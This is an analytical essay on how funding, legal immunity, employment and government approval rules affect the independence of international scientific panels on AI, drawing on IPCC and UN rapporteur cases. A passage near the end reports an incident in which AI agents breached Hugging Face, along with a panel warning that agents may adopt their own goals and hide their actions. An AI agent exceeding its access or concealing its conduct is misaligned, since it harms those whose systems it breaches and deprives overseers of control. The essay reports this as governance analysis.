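The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without its own budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The panel's preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay. The secretariat adds that the panel could not have done its work without them.

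The Assembly wanted donors' contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". The panel has named its donors, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from help in kind, which could include a meeting room or the loan of an official. They stress that these gaps are not evidence that donors control the panel.

The amounts matter because they determine how much harm a donor could do by leaving. If Germany paid for most of the support staff, it could endanger the next report by withdrawing. If the four donors gave equal shares, the panel could probably survive the loss of any one of them. The conditions on the money may matter even more. A donor that pays for general running costs has little say over what the panel studies, but one that pays only for a brief on a particular subject has partly set the agenda. Tucker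 and colleagues want contributions to go into a common pool, or at least a protected budget, so that no government's money can be matched to a particular report.

All three donor governments have nationals on the panel, but so do 34 other countries, so this doesn't suggest that a donation buys a seat.

Members are unpaid. In about three months they held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day plenary, mostly on top of their ordinary jobs. Any employer that gave them time for this work, whether a public university or a technology company, also supported the panel, but no employer appears on the list of donors. Unpaid work at this pace is hardest for people who are paid by the hour and for lecturers whose universities won't reduce their teaching.

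The General Assembly also suggested that donors pay for travel from developing countries. A member may feel indebted to a government if its embassy buys her ticket, but she has little reason to feel indebted to any one government if the fare comes from a common fund. The published list doesn't show who paid for whose travel.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the secretariat through his office. Two people in the secretariat handle fundraising and logistics, so the office that needs governments' money also organises the panel's work. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between it and the science. A government that disliked a draft could complain to Gill's office, which depends on governments' goodwill, without approaching a panel member.

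The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has some protection against this. It says that its secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. On paper, this gives the panel more control over its drafting staff than the treaty bodies have over theirs, but the staff still depend on another institution for their jobs. Nine more people, from UNESCO, the ITU and other parts of the UN, serve as rapporteurs, a role that usually involves recording discussions. If they summarise the discussions, they can influence what the 40 scientists remember agreeing, even without meaning to.

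### British staff and European fees

The International AI Safety Report relies much more on a single government. A British government team at the UK's AI Safety Institute served as the secretariat for the May 2024 interim edition, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). One person from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, worked with the team. The British state also held the copyright. The UK government notice on the report doesn't give the cost of these arrangements.

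The institute, which hosts the secretariat, tests advanced models and publishes its results, so it produced some of the kind of evidence the writers had to assess. A civil servant organising the drafts might hesitate to draw attention to a study that made her institute look careless. Bengio and the writers can overrule her, and although these arrangements give Britain an opportunity to influence the report, they don't show that it has done so. Britain's simplest threat would be to withdraw the staff. That would badly hurt the report unless another host stepped in, but it would also embarrass the government, which has presented the report as one of its achievements.

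Many members of the Expert Advisory Panel draw a salary from the government that nominated them. The UK government's membership list includes France's national coordinator for AI, the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure and a legal expert who works for an Italian minister's office. Reviewing drafts may well be part of their paid work. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee, is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a public institution. He also sits on the UN AI Panel, where he must not take instructions from any government. His salary is the same in both roles, but the two panels expect different things of him.

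Of the three panels, only the EU scientific panel has a published rule for paying its members. Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), experts earn a fee for each task they take on as a rapporteur or contributor to work the AI Office has requested. If the annual budget allows, the Commission also reimburses travel and pays living expenses during meetings when the secretariat considers it appropriate.

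Fees make it easier for people without a generous employer to take part, and a fee from the Commission doesn't make an expert dependent on her home government. But the AI Office jointly runs the secretariat, which consults the panel's chair and then chooses who gets the paid tasks. The secretariat is supposed to choose based on expertise, availability and other practical grounds. An expert who has annoyed the AI Office could still get less paid work, and she would struggle to prove why.

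The rule also seems to leave unrequested work unpaid. Suppose an expert suspects that a new model is dangerous and spends two weeks gathering evidence for a qualified alert. If the AI Office didn't ask for the work, she apparently can't charge for it, while a colleague who spends two weeks on a testing method the office ordered receives a fee. Most members have other jobs and may not care much about the money. The panel has existed only since June 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the fees affect which risks its experts choose to investigate.

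## Direct pressure by governments and the legal protection against it

A government that cannot influence an expert through nominations or money can threaten her directly. It can prosecute her, confiscate her papers, stop her from travelling, or dismiss her if it employs her. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects UN experts against some of these measures. Romania and Malaysia each disputed how far it protected one of their own nationals, and both disputes reached the International Court of Justice.

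### What section 22 protects

Section 22 of the convention covers "experts on missions", people who carry out a task for the UN but aren't on its staff. During the mission, a government may not arrest or detain them or seize their baggage. It may not search or confiscate their papers. When they communicate with the UN, they may use codes and receive papers and letters by courier or in sealed bags. They are also immune from any legal action over what they say, write or do in the course of the mission. That immunity continues after the mission ends, so a government can't sue experts over that work once their term is over. The immunity doesn't cover their private lives, so they can still be sued for, say, hitting a cyclist while on holiday.

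An expert's immunity exists for the UN's benefit, so only the Secretary-General can waive it. Under section 23, he must do so if he thinks the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. A ministry therefore gains nothing by pressing its expert to give up her immunity. It would have to persuade the Secretary-General, who may need its support on other matters.

The convention doesn't state whether experts have this protection against their own governments, which usually have the most power over them, but Mazilu's case settled that question.

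### Romania and Dumitru Mazilu

In 1984 Romania nominated Dumitru Mazilu, who held several government posts, to a UN sub-commission of human rights experts serving in their individual capacity. The sub-commission later asked him to write a report on human rights and young people. When it met in Geneva in August 1987, Mazilu was absent and it had received no report. Romania's diplomats wrote that he had suffered a heart attack, and a telegram signed "D. Mazilu" also gave heart trouble as the reason for his absence. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) describes what happened next.

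Mazilu's own letters began to reach the UN that winter. He wrote that he had been in hospital twice and that the government had forced him out of his posts. He was willing to come to Geneva, he said, but could not get a travel permit. In April 1988 he alleged that a special commission from the foreign ministry had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily". He complained of strong pressure on himself and his family.

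Romania said that Mazilu had applied for disability retirement and that doctors had approved it. His term on the sub-commission had ended in December 1987, and Romania had successfully nominated another national, Ion Diaconu, for the next term. In June 1988 its diplomats told the UN that Diaconu had offered to write the report instead. The UN replied that only the sub-commission or a body above it could reassign the work. If the UN had agreed, Romania could have replaced Mazilu as author without anyone having to decide whether it had silenced him.

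Mazilu missed the 1988 session too. He never received the UN's telegrams inviting him, and its office in Bucharest could not find him. A Romanian diplomat told the UN that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and that nobody would be allowed to visit him.

Romania argued that rapporteurs, who worked for the UN only occasionally, were not experts on missions. It added that even if they were, their protection began only when they left on a journey for the UN, and in their own country covered only what they said or wrote for the mission. On that reading, a government could avoid most of its obligations by refusing to let its expert leave.

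In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council voted 24 to 8, with 19 abstentions, to ask the court whether section 22 applied to Mazilu. The Council did not ask which privileges Mazilu had or whether Romania had violated them, so the court never decided whether Romania had to let him travel.

The court held unanimously that section 22 applied. It reasoned that a mission is any task the UN gives an expert, whether or not it involves travel. The convention expressly denies government representatives immunity against their own states but has no such rule for experts. Some states had also made reservations limiting the immunity of their own nationals or residents, which would have been unnecessary if experts had no protection at home. An expert can therefore rely on section 22 against her own government unless that government has made a valid reservation to it. The court declined to judge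 Mazilu's health, because it was for the UN to decide whether to keep him as rapporteur.

The opinion was not binding. The convention makes the court's opinions binding in disputes between the UN and a state, but Romania had rejected that clause when it joined. The Council therefore asked for ordinary legal advice under the UN Charter, which it could do without Romania's consent.

Nobody found out whether Romania would have followed the advice, because its communist government fell a week later. Mazilu had already sent his report to Geneva in instalments "through various channels", and the UN had circulated it five months before the court ruled. Romania had responded that he no longer had the intellectual capacity for unbiased analysis. The report reached its readers without the court's help, because Mazilu persisted and the sub-commission refused to replace him.

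### Malaysia and Param Cumaraswamy

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, became the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers in 1994. The following year, a British legal magazine quoted him in an article on Malaysian justice. He mentioned complaints that powerful businesspeople could manipulate the courts, and said he was still investigating. Two companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia. Other plaintiffs followed, and together they demanded more than $100 million.

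The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, determined that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. But Malaysia's foreign minister gave the court a certificate that left out this finding and invited the judge to decide the matter herself. The judge treated Annan's view as only an opinion and let the case continue. Because private companies had brought the lawsuits, the government could expose Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian, to ruin just by failing to defend his immunity.

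The Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice whether section 22 applied and what Malaysia's obligations were. In April 1999, the court decided by 14 votes to 1 that it did apply (*Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur*, 1999). It found Cumaraswamy immune for what he had told the magazine. When the Secretary-General finds that an expert spoke as part of a mission, national courts must presume that the finding is correct unless there are the most compelling reasons to disagree. Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding, and they should have settled the question of immunity first. Malaysia also had to ensure that Cumaraswamy did not pay the costs of the case. Anyone harmed by an expert's words can still seek compensation from the UN.

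Malaysia had made no reservation like Romania's, so it had to accept the opinion as decisive. In 2000 a court in Kuala Lumpur accepted Cumaraswamy's immunity and dismissed one of the lawsuits. He remained rapporteur until 2003.

The law protected Cumaraswamy much better than it protected Mazilu, but Cumaraswamy still faced lawsuits for more than three years. Another expert who saw this might decide that giving interviews is not worth the risk. The ruling should shorten such cases, because national courts must now decide questions of immunity at the start.

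### The American climate scientists

Immunity from lawsuits does not help an expert whose government is also her employer. Katherine Calvin was the chief scientist of the US space agency NASA. In July 2023 the IPCC had also elected her as one of two co-chairs of its group that assesses ways to limit climate change. In February 2025 the IPCC met in Hangzhou, China, to agree outlines for its next reports. The Trump administration prevented a US delegation that included Calvin from attending (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026, *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*). NASA also ended the contract for the staff who supported her group.

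*IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) reported that the United States had never before missed such a meeting. A NASA spokesperson said the contract ended because of guidance to cut non-essential consultants. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Creates Uncertainty for World's Crucial Climate Report* (2025) cited media reports that government scientists working on IPCC assessments had received a stop-work order. But Gavin Schmidt, who directed a NASA climate institute, wrote that there was no blanket ban on American scientists working with the IPCC. A scientist in a federal laboratory could easily have been unsure what was allowed.

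NASA dismissed Calvin in March. She still remained co-chair of the IPCC group of 222 scientists, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, saw "no route to her leaving that role". Her government could take away her job and staff, but it could not remove her from her international post.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. The IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and required no formal withdrawal. More than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would keep their roles as authors, editors and committee members, according to the American Geophysical Union's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*.

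US scientists could continue to take part in the IPCC because it accepts nominations from observer organisations as well as governments. When the State Department stopped nominating authors in 2025, ten American universities, colleges and research institutes formed an alliance to do so instead. The alliance nominated 282 people for the next assessment, and the IPCC chose 63 US scientists as authors. The alliance also raised money for their travel, which the State Department had previously paid for.

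The alliance could do less for federal scientists. Its chair, Pamela McElwee, told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number of them who put their names forward "dropped precipitously" because they felt unable to take part, but she gave no figures. If she is right, the government changed who would write the reports without having to bar each scientist individually.

These events show how much the effect of political pressure depends on who employs the expert. A Princeton professor needed a new nominator and a plane ticket, while a NASA scientist also had to worry about her job. The events do not show a government trying to make its experts change a finding, because the administration was rejecting the IPCC as a whole.

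### Pressure outside the law's reach

| Kind of pressure | Does section 22 protect the expert? |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit or prosecution over words spoken for the mission | Yes, even after the mission ends |
| Arrest, or seizure of baggage or papers | Yes, during the mission |
| Refusal of permission to travel | Unsettled, because the court was not asked in Mazilu's case |
| Pressure on the expert's family | Unsettled |
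| Financial sanctions by a foreign state | Disputed |
| Dismissal or loss of a grant | No specific protection |
| Quiet advice from a superior | No specific protection |

Section 22 also entitles experts to whatever privileges and immunities they need to work independently, and the specific protections it lists are only examples. A lawyer could argue that dismissing an expert for her findings violates this provision, but the expert would first have to prove that her findings were the reason. Romania could point to medical certificates to justify Mazilu's retirement, and NASA could point to a rule about consultants. A research council that turns down a grant application can say that other applications were better.

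Quiet advice is even harder to challenge. If a head of department remarks over lunch that this would be a bad year to be quoted on AI regulation, the expert has nothing to take to the UN. She can't even be sure the government had anything to do with it. The remark might be a threat, or a warning from a friend who has heard something and wants to protect her.

In Mazilu's case one judge, Jens Evensen of Norway, wrote in a separate opinion that the protection should extend to an expert's family to a reasonable degree. The court as a whole did not rule on this. Without such protection, a government can still put pressure on an expert after she moves abroad if her parents or children remain in the country.

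A state can also punish an expert it neither nominated nor employs. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the Italian lawyer who serves as the UN's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused her of working with the International Criminal Court to have Americans and Israelis prosecuted. The sanctions froze any property she had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with her. Because banks in other countries need access to the dollar, they often turn away people under American sanctions.

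The United Nations called sanctions on its experts unacceptable. Section 22 doesn't mention sanctions, and lawyers can disagree about whether an order from a government department counts as "legal process". In 1989 the United States was the only country to speak at the court's hearings on Mazilu, and it supported the UN's position.

Similar sanctions could particularly harm an AI researcher, since American companies provide many of the leading models and much of the computing power she might need. But members of the UN AI Panel are much less likely targets than Albanese. She had accused a US ally of genocide and called for prosecutions, while the panel assesses research and is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

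### Which AI experts are covered

No government is publicly known to have threatened or punished a member of any of the three AI panels for their work there. If one did, the member's protection would depend on the panel.

The UN General Assembly established the UN AI Panel "within the United Nations" and had its members serve in their personal capacity, but it did not mention immunity. In the Mazilu case, the International Court of Justice noted that the UN treats members of such committees as experts on missions. Experts do not need a salary or a contract to have this status. The panel's preliminary report also gives its members this status. A mission need not involve travel, so members are protected when they join an online meeting from home.

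A few states have made reservations that weaken this protection. For UN experts who are Mexican nationals, Mexico protects only their official papers, which could affect Carlos Coello Coello, the panel's Mexican member. The American reservation allows the United States to apply its immigration laws to foreigners who abuse their residence through activities outside their official work. This could matter to panel members from other countries who teach at American universities, but it does not affect the two American members. China has not accepted the clause that makes the court's opinions decisive, so an opinion in favour of a Chinese member might not bind China, just as the Mazilu opinion did not bind Romania.

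Panel members also talk to people who do not have their legal protection. The Assembly allows them to consult outside experts informally, but an engineer who tells them about a dangerous incident at her company is probably not on a mission for the UN. Section 22 is therefore unlikely to help her if she loses her job or her government prosecutes her. That risk may lead others to keep such information to themselves.

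The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists two safeguards on its website, service in a personal capacity and disclosure of interests, but neither covers what a member should do if her government threatens her. According to Oweke, states left the panel's leaders to write most of its working rules, so the leaders could add a procedure for such threats.

The Expert Advisory Panel is not a UN body, so the 1946 convention does not protect its members for their work on it. The UK government included no legal protection in its rules for the first International AI Safety Report. Members must rely on their employment contracts and on their own countries' laws on free speech and academic freedom, which vary widely. Civil servants on the panel have particularly little protection, because a superior who tells them what to say about a draft may only be giving them ordinary instructions.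 However, pressure on one member has a limited effect on the report, because the Chair decides its final wording.

The EU scientific panel also falls outside the 1946 convention. Most of its members live in EU countries, where they can usually challenge a prosecution or dismissal in independent courts. But those courts can't do much about a missed promotion or an informal warning.

Some experts serve on more than one panel, and their UN protection covers only their work for the UN. Bengio has immunity for what he says as co-chair of the UN AI Panel, but not for what he says as Chair of the International AI Safety Report. If he were sued over a remark about a government's AI policy that he had made in both roles, the court would first have to decide which role the lawsuit concerned.

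### Subjects that governments keep secret

The UN AI Panel must stay out of military matters, but many civilian risks from AI are also national security concerns. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers can also find them in military systems. The United Nations asked for candidates with expertise in AI security, and one member, Lior Rokach of Israel, studies machine learning for cybersecurity.

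Suppose a panel member from Norland also tests AI models for its government, and in a classified test a model breaks into the controls of a power station. She believes the panel is underestimating this risk. If she tells her colleagues about the test, section 22 should protect her from prosecution for words spoken in the course of her mission. Norland could reply that the panel has no military mandate and that revealing state secrets was not part of her task.

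After Cumaraswamy's case, Norland's judges would have to give great weight to the Secretary-General's view. But he might agree with Norland, or waive her immunity so that governments don't think UN panels encourage leaks. She can't know what he would do, and she could go to prison if she guesses wrong. The safe choice is to say nothing about the test. The panel would then publish a weaker warning than she thinks is justified, even though nobody had threatened her.

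Her papers are also difficult to protect. She may have panel drafts on the same laptop as files from her government work. Norland's security service could claim it was searching only for government files, or it could copy everything without telling her. Secretly copying the panel's drafts would violate section 22 as much as confiscating them, but she and the UN might never find out.

The rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report explicitly allow for secrecy. In them, the UK government wanted the process to be open and publicly known, but "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Nominees therefore don't have to choose between the report and their secrecy obligations, but a government can also have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence that its own nominee considers important.

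Most of the panels' work requires no secret information, because their task is to assess existing research. An expert who knows about a classified test can look for a published study that points to the same danger and urge her colleagues to take it seriously. This works only if someone has published such a study, and researchers and governments have good reasons not to publish details of the most dangerous AI abilities.

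## Who decides what a report says

A government can change a report without pressuring any expert if the rules give it a say over the wording. At the IPCC, member governments must approve every line of the summaries that most readers see. None of the three AI panels gives governments that much power, but a group at Oxford proposed a milder version of the IPCC's rule for the UN AI Panel.

### From outline to approved summary

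Governments influence an IPCC report before the writing starts. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and governments then decide whether to commission the report, what it should cover and how much to spend on it. They can use these decisions to keep subjects out. De Pryck's chapter *Governmental Approval*, based partly on her observation of IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" in an outline.

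The authors then write a first draft, which outside experts review and governments receive only for information. Governments and experts both review the second draft, and governments get at least eight weeks. Each government must send one set of comments, so its ministries have to settle their differences first. The authors must consider the comments but don't have to agree with them. Once the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see what a government asked for in writing.

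Governments' control over the final text depends on the document. They "accept" the full chapters, which means they agree that the text is balanced and comprehensive without debating each line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content. Governments "approve" the much shorter summary for policymakers line by line. Authors may then have to adjust a chapter to match the approved summary, and they must list any such changes in writing.

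An approval session usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium and delegates go through the text on a screen. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a corner of the room. If many object, two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, chair a separate group that can meet for days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the objections persist, governments can record their disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

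Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, and De Pryck thinks the IPCC could not overrule them without drawing severe criticism. This protects readers from false statements much better than from omissions, because deleting a statement doesn't contradict the chapters. To keep a sentence that governments want to delete, authors have to persuade them or threaten to leave. In 2014, governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day.

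Governments can also influence a summary without speaking at the session. Authors read the written comments beforehand to find out which statements a government might refuse to accept, and De Pryck notes that this can lead them to censor themselves.

### Counting the changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) made the most thorough comparison. It compared the drafts sent to governments for comment with the published versions for all eight summaries from the IPCC's 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%, whereas they should have shrunk if governments mainly removed what they disliked.

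Deletions were concentrated in two of the summaries. The 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change lost 47 words for every 100 added, and the 2014 summary on mitigation, or ways to limit climate change, lost 33. The other six lost between 7 and 17. Participants described the approval sessions for both summaries with heavy deletions as unusually tense. The tension may have caused the deletions, but Mach and colleagues suggest that the authors may also have rewritten these drafts so heavily before the sessions that delegates struggled to follow them and grew irritated.

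The researchers also classified 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts by purpose. The authors made 598 of them before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and these mostly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session were more often about policy relevance (15% of purposes, against 6% before the session) and emphasis and balance (17% against 12%), and less often about scientific rigour (10% against 18%).

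This is good evidence that most government involvement is editing rather than sabotage, but the researchers were classifying a text they had helped to produce. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote it. They knew why each change was made, which an outsider would not, but people who negotiated a compromise may be inclined to call it a clarification. Word counts also don't measure the importance of a change, since a summary can gain 500 words of useful examples and lose the one graph a minister would have remembered.

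Politically sensitive passages usually got longer too. One example is the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given limit. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions in the 2013 summary, and how governments approved that part last, after a long argument. Review comments and rumours had led the authors to expect objections, and they had prepared their chapter to withstand them. By Mach and colleagues' count, the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

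The IPCC's 2014 mitigation summary fared worse, losing three figures and ten panels that sorted countries by region or income. Governments were preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and a graph of emissions by income group would have shown negotiators which countries to press for larger cuts. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233 after a dispute over, among other things, a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

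Even here, governments didn't make the scientists sign anything false, and the material on income groups stayed in the longer report. But a minister who read only the summary would not know it was there. In 2014 governments removed a 156-word box about the climate convention's central goal from one summary, but in another they approved a box on the same goal and let it grow from 445 words to 593. The topic alone therefore doesn't explain what governments delete. Mach and colleagues think the skill of the scientists who chair the sessions makes a difference.

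*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) examines the 2014 synthesis report, which combined the findings of the whole assessment. About 450 people attended the Copenhagen session that approved its summary, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). De Pryck found that participants reached consensus on the document as a whole rather than on individual statements, because authors and governments all wanted to see their own perspectives in it. A government may therefore accept a sentence it dislikes because it won an argument earlier in the document, and counting individual changes can't reveal such bargains.

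Pressure is at least easier to observe at the IPCC than elsewhere, because reporters from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin sit in on the sessions and record who asked for what. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* used their account to argue that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the 2023 summary. That article doesn't count changes and may cover only the worst ones. But a government that wants a sentence removed has to ask in front of other governments and a reporter, which it would not have to do if it phoned a panel member privately.

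### Majorities and vetoes

How much a few loyal members can do depends on how the panel settles disagreements. Suppose a panel of 40 needs 21 votes to adopt a finding that Norland dislikes. Norland's two members would have voted for it on their own judgment, but they vote against it out of loyalty. This changes the result only if exactly 19 or 20 of the other 38 members are in favour. Below 19, the finding would have failed even with their support, and above 20 it passes without it.

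If each of the other 38 members is equally likely to vote for or against the finding, Norland's members change the result 25% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of voting for it, as might be true for a well-supported finding, they change the result only 1.5% of the time.

The consensus filter that Carraro described has a drawback. If any member can block the finding, and each has a 2% chance of doing so for whatever reason, the chance that none of the 40 members blocks it is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. The panel therefore loses the finding about 55% of the time, and Norland no longer needs a close vote or even a second loyal member to block it. If it took three members to block a finding, the panel would lose it less than 5% of the time.

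The calculation exaggerates the danger because it assumes that members decide separately and never compromise. If each of 195 governments at the IPCC had even a 1% chance of blocking a given line, about 86% of the lines would disappear, but the summaries actually grew. A government that objects will usually accept different wording, and few want to be the only one holding up a session that has run into the early morning. But those compromises can weaken a sentence, so the veto can do harm even when the sentence survives.

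### Who has the last word on the AI panels

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the International AI Safety Report avoids vetoes by giving its Chair the final say on its scope, writers and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel must meet at least twice while the writers prepare a report. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The Chair tries to reach consensus with the nominees on the panel but can overrule them. Nominees who are overruled may have their disagreement noted in the report.

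These rules were written to cover only the two versions of the first report, and the UK government intended to review them before any later one. The writers still decide the content of the 2026 edition, but nominees may no longer have a right to a dissenting footnote. Without that right, a nominee who loses an argument would have to publish the disagreement elsewhere, where readers would be less likely to notice it.

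Giving the Chair the last word makes a report hard for any one government to block, but it also leaves a government with only one person to persuade. The Chair's own views matter more than they would on a panel that votes. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so a sceptical reader may suspect a slant that comes from him rather than from any government.

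The UN AI Panel's reports need no approval from governments or the UN. Neither the General Assembly resolution that founded the panel, nor its FAQ, nor its preliminary report explains how the 40 members settle disagreements among themselves. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues called on the panel to publish its method, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. By the arithmetic above, two loyal members could be almost powerless or could block most of what they dislike, depending on that method.

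The only evidence on whether a single member can veto a sentence is the preliminary report's disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", which suggests that none can. Tucker and colleagues quote this as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger statement, because the actual wording allows for members who agree with all of it. Large groups of authors often include such a disclaimer, and a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper on how to organise international AI assessments has one too. It lets a group publish findings that some members doubt, but it also lets any member tell her ministry that she never agreed with a paragraph it dislikes.

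The EU scientific panel needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, so a few members who wanted to please the Commission could block an alert only if the other members were almost evenly divided.

### What the UN AI Panel has published

The preliminary report contains statements that governments would probably have fought over in an approval session. Its summary says the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". When governments approved the IPCC's mitigation summary in 2014, they removed figures that merely sorted countries into groups.

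The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also published almost exactly the finding that Norland's members opposed in the earlier example. The panel notes that once a company has released an open model, nobody can withdraw access to it, and people may use it for purposes such as writing malicious software. Most of the surrounding text is about the benefits and history of open models. This may be the result of a compromise, or the members may have thought the benefits deserved more space.

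Some passages resemble the harmless additions that committees tend to accept. The report names open models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and mentions projects in India, Japan and South Korea. Each of these places has at least one national on the panel. One of the Russian models, GigaChat, comes from Sberbank, where the panel member Andrei Neznamov works. Nothing shows that he asked for the mention, and a survey of open models could reasonably include it. But panel members have little reason to object to a sentence that pleases six delegations and does the others no harm, so consensus is less effective at keeping out flattery than at keeping out controversial material.

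The report also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That view suits the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, but it may also be the members' honest opinion. It comes close to the policy advice the panel is not supposed to give.

The September brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test, because the event was recent and embarrassing. The panel chose the subject itself and named both companies in the title. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), stopping the incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents, especially as they become more capable. The panel raised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide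 what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

The panel released the brief, labelled an "advance unedited version", on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. Under the IPCC's procedures, government review alone would have taken at least eight weeks, and the United States, which had voted against appointing the panel, could have held up every line about an American company. The brief shows that the panel can publish quickly on a subject that a powerful government may find uncomfortable.

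The brief doesn't show how the panel would treat a government that has influence over its members. It dealt mainly with a company's safeguards and training methods, and the United States had already given up much of its influence by rejecting the panel. None of the members works mainly for OpenAI, although one works for Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor. A similar accident at a laboratory run by a member's own government, or in a country that donates to the panel, would be a more revealing test.

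### What government approval buys

Supporters of government approval argue that it leads governments to accept a report as a fair basis for decisions. Rajendra Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the IPCC's latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in negotiations a month later. Campaigners also use the approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy. De Pryck, who criticizes other aspects of the process, considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing among policymakers. The UN's biodiversity panel has copied the approval process.

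Delegates can also improve a text. They know which terms will confuse a finance ministry and which proposals no government could carry out. De Pryck thinks most of their comments make the summaries clearer.

But governments don't always stand by what they approve. In 2018 the Trump administration approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had a statement added to the minutes that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. A government's approval also doesn't guarantee that its politicians know the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that even British members of parliament had missed one of the IPCC's central messages. Members of parliament don't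 attend approval sessions, though, so ministers and their officials may have been better informed.

Government approval also makes a panel less credible, because readers are less sure that the scientists wrote what they believed. Governments may qualify a sentence until it offends nobody but is no longer useful. They can also steer authors away from the political questions that matter most to negotiators. De Pryck reports that a small group of countries usually dominates the discussions, so the ownership Pachauri praised is less evenly shared than he suggested.

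Nobody has shown how much of the IPCC's influence comes from government approval of its summaries. Its influence may also come from its size, age and thoroughness, and from the unusually strong body of evidence it assesses. The case for approval looks weaker for AI than for climate change. A summary that takes months to negotiate could be out of date before governments finish it. Approval also makes a government more committed to a report only if that government wants the report to exist. If the UN AI Panel had needed governments' approval, the US government would have gained a veto over its findings while still regarding the panel as an overreach.

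### Footnotes and a two-thirds majority

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) tries to give governments a voice without giving any of them a veto. It proposes that 15 to 20 experts without current ties to governments or industry write the annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote explaining its dissent, but the council could change the experts' wording only if two thirds of its members agreed. The council would approve the final report by consensus or, if it could not reach consensus, by a two-thirds majority.

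| Report | Who settles the wording | What one objecting government can do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Governments, with the authors, by consensus | Hold up a line until others reword or delete it |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 rules | The Chair | Have its nominee's dissent noted |
| UN AI Panel | The 40 members, by an unstated rule | Nothing formal before publication |
| Oxford proposal | Experts, unless two thirds of a state council amend the text | Add a footnote |

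This rule would have worked well against a single hostile government. Norland would need 26 allies to remove the finding on open models, and without them it could only add a footnote. Many governments might not ask for one, because at the IPCC they dislike being named in a summary and usually prefer to have their reservations recorded in the minutes. That reluctance helps if the objection is weak. But a footnote could make a well-established finding look scientifically disputed when only a ministry disputes it.

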